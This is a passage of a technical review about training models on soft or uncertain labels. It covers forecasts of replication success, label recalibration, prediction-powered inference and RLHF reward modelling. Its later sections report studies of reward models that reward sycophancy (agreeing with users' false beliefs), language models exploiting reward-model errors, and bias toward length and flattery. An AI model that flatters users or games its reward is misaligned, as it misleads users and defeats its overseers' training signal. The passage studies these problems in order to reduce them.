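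A model can match the spread of the experts' probabilities without assigning those probabilities to the right claims. If experts give 30% to half of the claims and 70% to the rest, a model that gives 30% to a random half and 70% to the rest matches the spread exactly but has an expected AUC of 0.5.

### A contest with outcomes as the training target

In 2025 the Center for Open Science, the nonprofit that coordinated SCORE's replications, opened a contest for automated forecasts. Teams could train on hundreds of outcomes from earlier replication projects. For each new claim, they received the text of the finding, details of the article and, where available, the effect size and p-value. The p-value measures how easily chance alone could produce such a result.

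| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Claims scored | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Share of claims that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Teams that beat a constant forecast of 50% | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Gap in replication rate between the top-rated and bottom-rated fifths | 4 points | 45 points | 32 points |

A constant forecast of 50% always has a Brier score of 0.25. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025) reports that every team in the first round did worse than that, though all of them beat random numbers.

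The organisers then released the first round's outcomes for training. *Predicting Replicability Challenge: Rounds 1 and 2* reports that the median AUC rose from 0.53 in the first round to 0.66 in the second. The extra outcomes may have helped, since they came from the same programme as the new test claims. But seven of the 15 teams were new, and returning teams could change their methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate their effect. The Center for Open Science wants models to score consistently below 0.20 before anyone relies on them to evaluate research.

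The third round used claims from a different project, on health behaviour. The teams could still tell stronger claims from weaker ones, but their probabilities were less well calibrated. The Center for Open Science suggests that the teams had grown used to the higher replication rates of the earlier rounds. If a team's probabilities averaged 55% and only 46% of the claims replicated, that bias alone would add about 0.008 to its Brier score.

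Chance also matters more with 41 claims than with 130. Suppose a well-calibrated team forecasts either 35% or 65% on every claim. Its expected Brier score is 0.2275, which is better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. Yet it would score worse than 0.25 about 15% of the time with 41 claims, and 3% of the time with 130.

### Why the SCORE systems failed

The SCORE systems learned to predict what experts would say. The experts' own forecasts had an AUC of 0.76, so a system that imitated them perfectly would have had the same AUC. Most of the information must therefore have been lost because the systems imitated the experts imperfectly, not because expert judgment was the target.

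A model that only partly imitates the experts loses much of their accuracy. Suppose its predictions have a correlation of 0.4 with the experts' forecasts and no other connection to the outcomes. If the forecasts for each type of claim follow bell curves of equal width, the model's AUC is only about 0.60. On a test of 37 outcomes, the standard error of that AUC is about 0.09, so the model would be hard to distinguish from guessing.

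Changing the target to outcomes did not by itself solve the problem in the contest's first round, or in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026). Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues trained software traders on 402 replication outcomes, using 41 features of each claim, and tested them on 30 SCORE claims. According to a review on PREreview, a site for critiques of preprints, the software's market prices all fell between about 62% and 76%. The market therefore predicted that all 30 claims would replicate.

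The inputs may have been too weak, although some simple ones are informative. Across the 103 findings analyzed in *Predicting replicability* (2021), the original studies' p-values were related to whether the findings replicated. In *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments* (2019), Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues trained models on outcomes from four projects and reached an AUC of 0.77. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) tests a calculated replication probability called predictive power, which had a Brier score of 0.216, slightly better than the 0.220 of prediction markets.

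These successes may not carry over to SCORE. Altmejd and colleagues studied psychology and economics experiments and tested their models by cross-validation, so the test cases came from the same projects as the training cases. SCORE also covers fields such as education, sociology and political science. In Chakravorti and colleagues' data, 351 of the 402 training outcomes came from psychology and economics, and 11 came from education and political science.

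A single replication is also an imperfect test of whether a claim is true. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, simulated studies like those in SCORE and found that, at typical sample sizes, the usual criteria cannot reliably determine whether a replication succeeded. If half of the claims are true, and replications give the wrong answer for 10% of true claims and 10% of false ones, a model with a true AUC of 0.80 will appear to have an AUC of 0.74. These errors make every forecaster look worse, so they can't explain why the experts did better than the machines.

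Weak inputs and too few relevant outcomes therefore explain the failure better than the use of expert labels does. None of these studies tested this directly by training the same model on the same inputs, once with the experts' forecasts and once with outcomes, and comparing the two versions on new replications.

### Correcting the scale of the labels

If the experts' probabilities are in the right order but on the wrong scale, a developer can fit a correction to the resolved cases and apply it to all the labels. *Platt scaling* uses a straight line in log-odds:

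corrected log-odds = a + b × expert's log-odds

The developer chooses a and b to minimise cross-entropy on the resolved cases, which is a logistic regression with one input. Changing a moves every label up or down, and changing b stretches or compresses the labels around 50%. For example, a = 0 and b = 0.5 would suit an overconfident expert, because 90% becomes 75% and 10% becomes 25%. Setting b = 1 and a = −0.69 halves the odds, so 80% becomes 67%.

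*Isotonic regression* assumes only that a higher label should never mean a lower probability. It starts with the observed frequency at each label and merges neighbours that are out of order. Suppose there are ten resolved cases at each of four labels:

| Expert's label | Observed frequency | Isotonic correction |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 10% |
| 40% | 40% | 35% |
| 60% | 30% | 35% |
| 80% | 70% | 70% |

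This method can correct distortions of any shape, but it also fits chance variation in the outcomes. If none of the ten cases labelled 20% had come true, it would change every such label to 0%. With only a few dozen outcomes, Platt scaling is usually safer because it fits only two numbers. With either method, the developer should set aside some outcomes to test whether the correction helps.

Correcting the labels before training is better than correcting the model's predictions afterwards, because a model learns average labels. Suppose half the patients in one group are labeled 90% and half are labeled 50%, while everyone in another group is labeled 70%. A model trained on the raw labels predicts 70% for both groups, and no formula applied to those predictions can separate them. Correcting the labels first, with a = 0 and b = 0.5, gives averages of 62.5% and 60.4%.

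Neither method can separate cases that have the same label. In the earlier example, the expert says 70% for two groups with true rates of 60% and 80%. The expert is already calibrated overall, so neither method has anything to correct.

Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration*, show that calibrated labels can still mislead a developer about how good a model could become. They use soft labels to estimate the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve. Suppose half of a clinic's patients are ill, and a blood test reveals exactly which ones. A classifier given the test result could avoid all errors. An expert who says 50% for everyone is perfectly calibrated, but her labels imply that every classifier will be wrong half the time. Ushio and colleagues prove that isotonic regression gives the right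 estimate, given enough data, if the original labels rank the cases in the correct order.

Their work also suggests a simple check. If a model makes clearly fewer errors on known outcomes than the soft labels imply is possible, the labels are too uncertain. This happened with a two-class version of CIFAR-10, where people's votes implied a minimum error rate higher than the rate an existing neural network had achieved. The votes exaggerated the uncertainty because people had judged shrunken images, while the official labels came mainly from the search terms used to find the images before shrinking.

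Recalibration also can't correct the order when experts rank cases wrongly, as with the practitioners' breast cancer estimates after a negative mammogram. If labels are too high for men and too low for women, a single curve may leave both errors in place. Fitting a separate value of a for each group would help, but it requires outcomes from both.

### Prediction-powered inference

Sometimes a developer wants to know an average, such as the share of all 3,000 claims that would replicate. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, estimates it by adding two averages:

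estimate = mean label over all cases + mean of (outcome − label) over the resolved cases

Suppose the experts' labels average 60% over the 3,000 claims. Researchers try to replicate a random sample of 200, whose labels average 58%, and half of the replications succeed. The sample's labels are 8 points too high on average, so subtracting 8 points from 60% gives an estimated replication rate of 52% for all the claims. The outcomes alone would give 50%, but the experts rated the sampled claims slightly lower than the full set, and the method adjusts for this. A bias that raises every label by the same amount doesn't change the estimate, because the correction subtracts it.

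The gain in precision depends on how closely the labels follow the outcomes. When half of the outcomes are 1, their variance is 0.25. Suppose that differences in the claims' true probabilities account for 0.105 of this and chance for the other 0.145. If the experts' noise has a standard deviation of 0.15, it adds 0.0225 to the chance component, so the errors have a variance of 0.1675. With 200 outcomes, the standard errors are

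- outcomes alone: √(0.25 / 200) = 0.035
- outcomes and expert labels: √(0.1675 / 200) = 0.029.

The 200 outcomes are now worth about 300. The mean label has some sampling error too, but with 3,000 labels it hardly matters.

Labels that correlate weakly with outcomes can add more noise to the estimate than they remove. To prevent this, the developer can multiply the labels by a factor λ in both averages and choose the λ that gives the estimate the smallest variance. When labels are plentiful, the best λ reduces the number of outcomes needed by a fraction r², where r is the correlation between labels and outcomes.

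Under the bell-curve assumption, the experts' AUC of 0.76 corresponds to a correlation (r) of about 0.45, so their forecasts could replace about 20% of the replications. *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) found a median correlation of only 0.23 between replication results and the various human and machine predictions. Forecasts with that correlation could replace about 5% of the replications.

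The same idea can correct the training of a model. The developer minimises

mean loss on the labels, over all cases + mean of (loss on the outcome − loss on the label), over the resolved cases.

If the resolved cases are representative, the corrected loss has the same expected value as the loss on outcomes, so the experts' bias doesn't affect what the model learns in the long run. For each group of cases the model can distinguish, it learns the mean label plus the mean error (outcome minus label).

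In a small group, however, the mean error may depend on very few outcomes. Suppose the labels in a group average 10%, and the three patients with known outcomes had labels averaging 15% but were all healthy. The mean error is −15 points, so the target becomes −5%. The training loss then keeps falling as the prediction approaches 0, and training never converges. When outcomes are scarce, estimating one correction for many groups together is safer.

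### How many outcomes a check needs

A developer who suspects that the experts are biased can compare their average label with the average outcome. To have an 80% chance of detecting a bias at the usual 5% significance level, the check needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (variance of the errors) / (bias)²

resolved cases. The 1.96 sets the significance level and the 0.84 sets the 80% chance, which statisticians call the power of the test. The table uses the error variance of 0.1675 from the previous example.

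| Average bias | Resolved cases needed |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 3,280 |
| 5 points | 525 |
| 10 points | 131 |
| 20 points | 33 |

By this formula, the smallest average bias that could be reliably detected is about 19 points with the 37 replications that Mody and colleagues used, and about 7 points with all 274 replicated claims.

Such a check is seldom worthwhile for a single kind of case. In the earlier break-even example, outcomes from 75 similar cases were as good a training target as expert labels with a five-point bias. Anyone with 525 outcomes for that kind of case could train on them instead of expert labels.

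Checking expert labels against a few known outcomes is worthwhile when the labels have the same bias across many kinds of case. Suppose there are 50 kinds, each with ten or eleven resolved cases and 300 expert labels. If the true rate for a kind is 30%, estimating it from ten outcomes would give a typical error of 14.5 points. The expert labels would have a typical error of 5.1 points, nearly all of it bias. Pooling all 525 outcomes gives an estimate of the shared bias with a standard error of 1.8 points, and subtracting that estimate from the labels lowers their typical error to about 2 points.

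If the bias varies between kinds, with a standard deviation of four points around the average, the same correction lowers the typical error only from 6.5 points to 4.5. A developer can check for this by comparing measured bias across a few broad groups, such as diseases or academic fields, but each group needs as many outcomes as the table shows for the whole set.

A bias can be corrected before it is statistically significant. Suppose similar panels have usually been off by about 10 points in one direction or the other, and 37 outcomes suggest that this panel's labels are 12 points too high, with a standard error of 6.7 points. Weighing that estimate against the other panels' record gives a correction of 12 × 10² / (10² + 6.7²), or about 8 points. With more outcomes, the correction would move closer to the measured bias.

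### When the resolved cases are not typical

All these calculations assume that the resolved cases are like the unresolved ones. SCORE's organisers began with a random selection of papers, but researchers could replicate only studies for which they had the money, skills and data. They completed replications for 164 of the 1,500 eligible papers. Psychology made up 24% of the original sample and 35% of the completed replications.

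Suppose experts' probabilities are accurate for claims that are easy to test and 10 percentage points too high for claims that are hard to test. If the two types are equally common, the average bias is 5 points. But if 180 of 200 replications involve easy claims, the measured bias averages 1 point, and the developer might conclude that the labels need no correction.

The remedy is to give each resolved case a weight inversely proportional to its chance of being tested. In this example, each hard claim would count nine times as much as each easy one, and the measured bias would average the correct 5 points. Weighting also makes the estimate less precise. Because half of the result now depends on 20 cases, the 200 weighted outcomes are only as informative as 72 from a simple random sample.

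Organisers can plan for this when they decide which claims to test. Liu and colleagues describe a *decision market*, in which forecasts influence which claims researchers replicate, but a random draw makes the final choice. Organisers can then spend most of their money on doubtful claims while giving every claim some chance of being chosen. Because they know those chances, they can calculate the weights exactly instead of estimating them afterwards.

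Weighting can't help with cases whose outcomes have no chance of being observed. If physicians never order a test for a certain type of patient, the resolved cases include no such patients to weight more heavily. Statisticians use the term *positivity* for the requirement that every kind of case have some chance of an observed outcome. Prediction-powered inference also requires it because the method can't measure the experts' error where no outcomes are observed.

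*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) suggests relying on experts for the cases on which they consistently agree and on outcomes for the rest. When experts always make the same decision about a type of case, they may have good reason to be sure of it, and that decision often prevents the outcome from being observed.

They tested the idea on calls to a child-abuse hotline, where a worker decides whether to send someone to investigate. Existing models predict whether the authorities will later remove the child from the home. This outcome misses children who are at risk but whose families could be helped without removal. It also depends on the worker's decision, because if the worker rejects the call, nobody learns what an investigation would have found.

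Only one worker assessed each call, so De-Arteaga and colleagues had to infer whether others would have agreed. They trained a model to predict the workers' decisions. When the model was very confident about a call, they estimated how much its prediction depended on each worker's past decisions. If it depended on many workers, they treated the decision as consistent and used it as the training label; otherwise, they kept the observed outcome. The resulting model was significantly more precise on high-risk cases that the removal outcome did not fully capture.

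The labels in this study were decisions, which depend on the drawbacks of an unnecessary visit as well as the risk to the child. A developer who collected probabilities from several experts for each case could measure agreement directly and keep the average as a soft label. If five physicians all said 3%, the label would be 3%, which still allows for the one patient in 33 who is ill.

But De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that experts can agree because they share a mistaken belief or a prejudice, and that the data alone cannot rule this out. They recommend comparing how often the consistent decisions go against each demographic group. A large difference is a warning sign, but it could reflect a real difference in risk. The comparison would also miss a bias that affects all groups equally.

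A small random audit would be more informative. If a hospital tested a random 2% of the patients whom all its physicians considered low-risk, each result would represent 50 of them. The audit would restore positivity and measure the physicians' error where they are most confident. The equivalent for comatose patients whose doctors agree that recovery is hopeless would be to continue life support for a random few, which many families and hospitals would refuse.

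## Training reward models on uncertain preferences

Developers train chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A rater picks the better of two answers to the same request, and a reward model learns to give that answer a higher score. The developer then trains a language model to write answers that score well. For most requests, no later event will prove one answer better, so the raters' judgments are the only target. Soft labels, which give the probability that one answer is better instead of naming a winner, stop the rewards from growing without limit, but they pass on any bias that the raters share.

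### From a preference to a reward

Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, the Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that a person prefers A as

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

The log-odds of preferring A therefore equal the difference in reward. Only this difference affects the probability, so adding 5 to the reward of every answer to a request leaves the probabilities unchanged.

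Training minimises the usual cross-entropy between the label q and the predicted probability p. The slope of this loss with respect to the reward gap is p − q. Training on a label of 70% therefore widens the gap only until it reaches ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85, where the slope is zero. With a hard label of 1, the slope is always negative, so widening the gap always lowers the loss, for example from 0.127 at a gap of 2 to 0.007 at a gap of 5.

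Hard labels don't always make the reward gap grow without limit. If 100 raters compare the same two answers and 70 choose A, the gap also stops growing at 0.85 when the model is trained on their separate votes. It does grow without limit if the developer records only the majority's choice, or if each pair has a single vote and the model is flexible enough to memorise it.

Developers usually subtract a penalty, weighted by β, from the reward when the model moves away from the starting model. In the ideal solution, training multiplies the starting odds of writing A rather than B by e^(gap / β), so the size of the gap matters. The table shows how often the trained model chooses A if the starting model is equally likely to write either answer.

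| Label for A | Reward gap | Share of A with β = 1 | Share of A with β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.85 | 70% | 84% |
| 75% | 1.10 | 75% | 90% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 90% | 98.8% |

A rater who says 90% when 75% is right doubles the reward gap, from 1.10 to 2.20. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that multiplying all rewards by a constant is equivalent to dividing the penalty weight β by that constant. Doubling every gap therefore affects the trained model like halving the penalty.

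If all raters exaggerate equally, the developer can correct for it by doubling β. Some methods don't need this correction. The original GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, which cancels any constant factor. Best-of-N sampling, which generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, depends only on how the rewards rank the answers.

Uneven exaggeration does more harm. Suppose people prefer accurate answers to inaccurate ones 80% of the time and polished answers to plain ones 75% of the time, and the two effects add in log-odds. An accurate but plain answer then scores 1.39 − 1.10 = 0.29 higher than a polished but inaccurate one. If raters say 90% for polish and still 80% for accuracy, the inaccurate answer scores 0.81 higher, and no choice of β restores the right order.

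### What a 70% preference can mean

A label of 70% for answer A can come from four different situations:

- A rater is unsure. The answers give different dates for a treaty, and she thinks there is a 70% chance that A's date is right.
- A rater has a mild preference. She is certain that A is slightly better written, and the developer records "slightly better" as 70%.
- Raters disagree. Of 100 people, 70 firmly prefer the brief answer A and 30 firmly prefer the detailed answer B.
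- Raters slip. Everyone who reads both answers prefers A, but 60% of raters click at random, so 30% of the votes go to B.

Training produces the same reward gap of 0.85 in every case, but the cases need different treatment. For the treaty question, someone should look up the date and change the label to 0 or 100%. The mild preference calls for a small gap, and further checking wouldn't change that. Where random clicks hide a unanimous preference, the label should be close to 100%, and a majority vote among 25 such raters would pick the better answer 98% of the time. When people really disagree, a majority vote ignores the preferences of 30% of them.

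A soft label doesn't serve those people well either. With β = 1 and equal starting odds, the trained model writes the brief answer 70% of the time, whoever is asking. A user then has a 58% chance (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) of getting the version she prefers. Always writing the brief answer would satisfy 70% of users, and asking them which length they want could satisfy nearly all.

Disagreement can even make it impossible to represent raters' preferences with a single scale of rewards. Suppose a third of raters rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds of raters then prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. No set of rewards can reproduce all three preferences, and the best Bradley–Terry fit gives the answers equal rewards, just as it would if every rater were indifferent.

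### Choices that reveal the cost of a mistake

A preference probability also leaves out the stakes. A rater may be 70% sure that answer A gives the right dose of a drug and still choose B, because B's dose would do less harm if wrong. Her choice reveals something about her values that it wouldn't if one answer were obviously right and the other obviously wrong.

Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, analyse how much an observer can learn about people's preferences from decisions they make under uncertainty. In one example, a doctor decides whether to treat emergency patients for a heart attack. She assigns a loss of c to treating a healthy patient and 1 − c to missing a heart attack, so her best rule is to treat whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least c. If she treats every patient above 10% and none below, she regards a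 miss as nine times as bad as a needless treatment. If test results were always conclusive, doctors with different values of c would make the same decisions, so an observer could learn nothing about c.

They prove that the number of decisions needed to estimate the threshold c to within ε is proportional to 1 / (p_c × ε), where p_c measures how common cases are near the threshold. Halving the error therefore takes twice as many decisions, compared with four times as many for an ordinary average. The threshold can also be recovered when people decide imperfectly, for example because they ignore part of the information.

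However, the observer in this analysis uses the true probabilities, which may differ from the doctor's beliefs. Suppose she starts treating at a true risk of 5% because she believes it is 10%. The observer will conclude that she considers a miss 19 times as bad as a needless treatment, when she considers it nine times as bad. Asking for her probability along with her decision would let the observer separate her estimate of the risk from how she weighs the two errors. Similarly, a developer could ask raters how likely each answer is to be correct and, separately, which one they would rather give to a user.

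Laidlaw later worked with Anand Siththaranjan and Dylan Hadfield-Menell on reward models that predict a distribution of rewards for each answer (2024). More recent work builds on this idea to separate an answer's quality from disagreement about it.

### Finding slips among single votes

With early RLHF datasets, developers often had to guess why raters disagreed. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng et al., 2024) cites agreement rates of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers, and 72.6% among OpenAI's labellers. Very different patterns of disagreement can produce the same rate. Two raters would agree about 73% of the time if people split 84–16 on every pair of responses, or if they split evenly on 55% of pairs and all agreed on the rest.

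Each pair in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of conversations, has one answer that a rater chose and one that the rater rejected. To sort these pairs, Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same data in different orders, then averaged the gap between the two answers' rewards across the models. For about a quarter of the pairs, the rejected answer had the higher average reward.

On separate validation data, the original labels matched GPT-4's choices for 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the largest gaps in favour of the chosen answer, 54.4% of pairs with gaps near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the largest gaps in favour of the rejected answer. Reversing the labels of the lowest-ranked 20% of the training pairs improved a reward model trained on them. Soft labels helped on the pairs with the strongest preferences, where a model trained on hard labels quickly reduced its training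 loss to nearly zero by learning superficial patterns.

The ten models share any bias in their shared training votes. They also can't distinguish a mistake from a sincere minority view, so reversing the suspicious labels could remove minority views along with mistakes. Newer datasets such as MultiPref and HelpSteer3 provide several judgments per pair, so developers can measure disagreement directly.

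### Rating scales as soft labels

Raters can also report how much better one answer is than another. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) note in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* that the Llama 3 team collected four grades of preference but treated the top two as the same and discarded comparisons with the other grades. Liu and colleagues instead convert each grade into a soft label, such as 50% for a tie and 75% for "slightly better", and train with the Bradley–Terry loss.

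Their theory has one condition, which is that for every pair, raters' labels must on average equal the share of the whole population that prefers the first answer. This is the earlier zero-error condition with a vote share in place of the outcome. If it holds, they prove that grades are at least as good as binary votes by a standard measure of how easily a model can fit noise.

The condition is harder to meet in practice than the usual assumption about binary votes, though Liu and colleagues argue that it is no stricter. A randomly chosen person's vote is automatically an unbiased estimate of the population's vote share, but a grade is unbiased only if raters use the scale correctly. Liu and colleagues suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the answer, which requires each rater to predict other people's opinions. If raters choose "slightly better" for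 pairs on which people split 60–40, the reward gap will be 1.10 instead of 0.41.

To test the effect of finer scales, they used a strong reward model to assign a probability to each pair in a public dataset. They then drew labels with two, three or five levels from those probabilities and trained two small models. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a set of comparisons from outside the training data, averaged over five runs.

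| Training labels | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probabilities | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from adding a tie option. But the labels were unbiased by construction, so the experiment shows how much a finer scale helps when raters use it perfectly. It did not test whether people use it that way.

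A second experiment varied the proportion of ties among 32,768 training pairs. Without ties, the models' cross-entropy against the reference probabilities was 1.04 for Llama and 6.48 for Gemma, whereas predicting 50% for every pair would have given 0.69. When a quarter of the pairs were ties, the figures fell to 0.33 and 0.60. Cross-entropy was probably high without ties because nothing kept the reward gaps from growing. Accuracy on RewardBench changed little, from 76.6% to 76.7% for Llama and from 83.2% to 84.9% for Gemma, so checking only accuracy would have missed most of the problem.

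### Soft labels without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It treats β times the logarithm of how much more likely an answer has become since the start of training as that answer's reward. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) compares three losses for this method. Let h be the reward gap in favour of the preferred answer, q the label for that answer, and σ the Bradley–Terry formula that turns a gap into a probability:

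- DPO with rounded labels: −ln σ(h)
- conservative DPO: −q ln σ(h) − (1 − q) ln σ(−h)
- geometric DPO: −ln σ((2q − 1)h).

Conservative DPO uses the ordinary soft-label loss, so training on a 70% preference stops widening the gap once it reaches 0.85. Geometric DPO multiplies the gap by 0.4 for a 70% preference, which therefore has a weaker effect than a certain one but never stops widening the gap. It multiplies the gap by zero for a tie, so ties have no effect on training. In geometric DPO, the label determines how much a comparison counts, but it isn't a probability that the model is trained to match.

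Another language model, PaLM 2-L, supplied the soft labels and judged how often the trained models' answers beat GPT-4's. The table includes results for Plasma Plan, a set of everyday planning tasks with many uncertain preferences, and for Anthropic's helpfulness data.

| Training method | Wins on Plasma Plan | Wins on Anthropic Helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 24.5% | 5.7% |
| DPO with rounded labels | 66.2% | 16.2% |
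| Conservative DPO | 35.7% | 16.1% |
| Geometric DPO | 72.4% | 19.8% |

Conservative DPO was the best of the three at predicting which of two plans the judge would prefer, yet it wrote much worse plans than the others. The paper's explanation is that accurate preferences may be too weak to overcome the starting model's tendencies. Suppose the starting model writes the worse of two answers ten times as often as the better one. With β = 1, a gap of 0.85 multiplies the odds of the better answer by 7/3, so the model still writes the worse one about four times as often, and writes it every time if it always outputs its most likely answer.

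Soft labels can still describe preferences accurately. The label determines how much better an answer appears to be, but the developer still has to decide how strongly the model should act on it. In the same example, lowering β to 0.25 would make the better answer about three times as likely as the worse one. The experiment doesn't show which method people would prefer, since one language model both supplied the labels and judged the results.

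### Separating quality from disagreement

Bradley–Terry can represent disagreement only by making the reward gap smaller. A variance-aware reward model instead predicts two numbers for each answer, a mean reward r and a standard deviation s. The probability that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 is then

Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With this formula, two answers can differ greatly in average quality and still divide raters because opinions about them vary widely.

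Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, show why comparisons alone can't determine both the means and the standard deviations. Doubling all of them leaves every preference probability unchanged. For example, a 70% preference could reflect a gap of 0.52 between the means with a combined standard deviation of 1, or a gap of 5.2 with a combined standard deviation of 10.

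Their solution is to collect two yes-or-no "anchor" labels for individual answers, such as whether an answer is at least acceptable and whether it is good. If these thresholds are at rewards of 0 and 1, an answer that passes the lower one 84% of the time and the higher one 50% of the time must have a mean reward of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If it passes them 69% and 50% of the time, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2. The two thresholds give two equations, which are enough to solve for the mean and standard deviation.

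The models were trained on datasets with several judgments per comparison, using vote shares as the soft labels. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench for models with 3 billion parameters. Each range covers the results from three sources of anchor labels.

| Reward model | Trained on MultiPref | Trained on HelpSteer3 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 75.9% | 77.7% |
| Bradley–Terry, soft labels | 71.7% | 79.4% |
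| Mean and variance, no anchors | 73.2% | 78.7% |
| Mean and variance, two anchors | 78.4–82.1% | 79.9–83.8% |

Training on soft labels lowered accuracy on RewardBench with MultiPref but raised it with HelpSteer3. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, soft labels gave better Brier scores than majority labels, at 0.236 against 0.295 with MultiPref and 0.267 against 0.285 with HelpSteer3.

The anchors clearly helped, but not necessarily by measuring disagreement. They came from a strong external reward model or from DeepSeek language models, so they added information about quality that the other reward models in the comparison didn't have. One model's score for an answer also doesn't show how much people disagree about it. Collecting anchor labels from several people would test the idea better.

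Fang and colleagues also used the reward models to train a language model and scored its answers with another reward model. The answers soon got worse under reward models that used majority labels or had a variance but no anchors, as the language model learned to exploit errors in the reward. They report no such rapid decline for soft-label Bradley–Terry or the anchored models. When they used the anchored models to choose the best of several answers, subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean reward improved the choices.

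If a developer knows why people disagree, the reward itself can differ between groups. *Labels have Human Values* (Parappan and Henao, 2026) groups judgments by the values behind them, using raters' written reasons or an established list of values. Its model learns rewards for each group and divides the reward gap by a group-specific number, u. For example, a gap of 1.10 gives a preference of 75% when u is 1 and 90% when u is 0.5. But a low u could mean that a group cares more or that its members are overconfident, and preference labels alone can't distinguish these explanations.

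Even when raters agree, a reward model's scores can be uncertain because it was trained on too few similar requests. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares ways to estimate this kind of uncertainty, such as training several models and measuring how much their rewards differ. The size of the model and the choice of starting model mattered most. Collecting more labels reduces this uncertainty but doesn't resolve disagreements between people with different tastes.

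### Agreement with the user

When most raters share a preference for something other than quality, collecting more labels does not remove that bias. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves this for sycophancy, defined as agreeing with a user's false belief. The paper considers an ideal reward model, fitted to the exact probability that people prefer any answer to any other. If Bradley–Terry can represent those preferences, agreeing answers get a higher average reward than correcting ones exactly when the average log-odds of people preferring the agreeing answer are positive. For example, if people prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in every pair, its average reward is 0.41 higher.

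Soft labels can still prevent a small bias from becoming a large one. Suppose 55% of raters favour the agreeing answer in nine pairs, but only 5% do in a tenth. The average label is 50%, so a model that learns a single reward gap between agreeing and other answers for all ten pairs learns a gap of zero. With majority labels, the agreeing answer is preferred in nine of the ten pairs, and the gap becomes 2.20.

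Shapira and colleagues also measured the bias in public reward models. For each question containing a user's mistaken belief, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. The reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-reward answer from a larger set made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

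Human raters favour agreement less than this might suggest. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how much answers in three preference datasets agreed with the user. They also recorded whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows how often the preferred answer agreed with the user more or less than the alternative did. The last three rows give the difference in percentage points.

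| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Preferred answer less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Difference, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Difference, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Difference, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Raters in HH-RLHF chose the more agreeable answer 59% of the time, excluding ties, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.35. Much of this preference is appropriate, since a good answer should agree with a valid claim. But a reward model that can't distinguish valid claims from invalid ones learns the same average gap for both, and soft labels don't help it distinguish them.

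The bias also depends on who rates the answers and how. Chatbot Arena collects votes from users of an open website, while Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries to study diverse values. Choosing different raters or giving them different instructions may therefore reduce sycophancy more than changing the label format.

### Length, formatting and confident wording

Reward models often give more weight to length and formatting than people do. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to make them longer, more list-like, more technical, more flattering or vaguer while keeping the rest as similar as possible. On average, these features had a correlation of −0.12 with people's preferences and +0.36 with a strong reward model's preferences.

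Part of the difference came from the training data. When only one of two answers in that data used a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. The reward models preferred the list version in 89.5% of the rewritten pairs. Soft labels would not prevent this amplification. A model that correctly learned a 65.5% preference would give lists a reward advantage of 0.64, so the list would get the higher reward every time two answers were otherwise equal. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the exaggerated version was labelled as worse. This reduced the average difference between the models' and people's preference rates for the exaggerated versions from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points.

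*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found a consistent but modest preference for longer answers among human raters, and length alone did not reliably separate chosen answers from rejected ones. Soft labels would preserve a preference of this size, but majority labels could exaggerate it.

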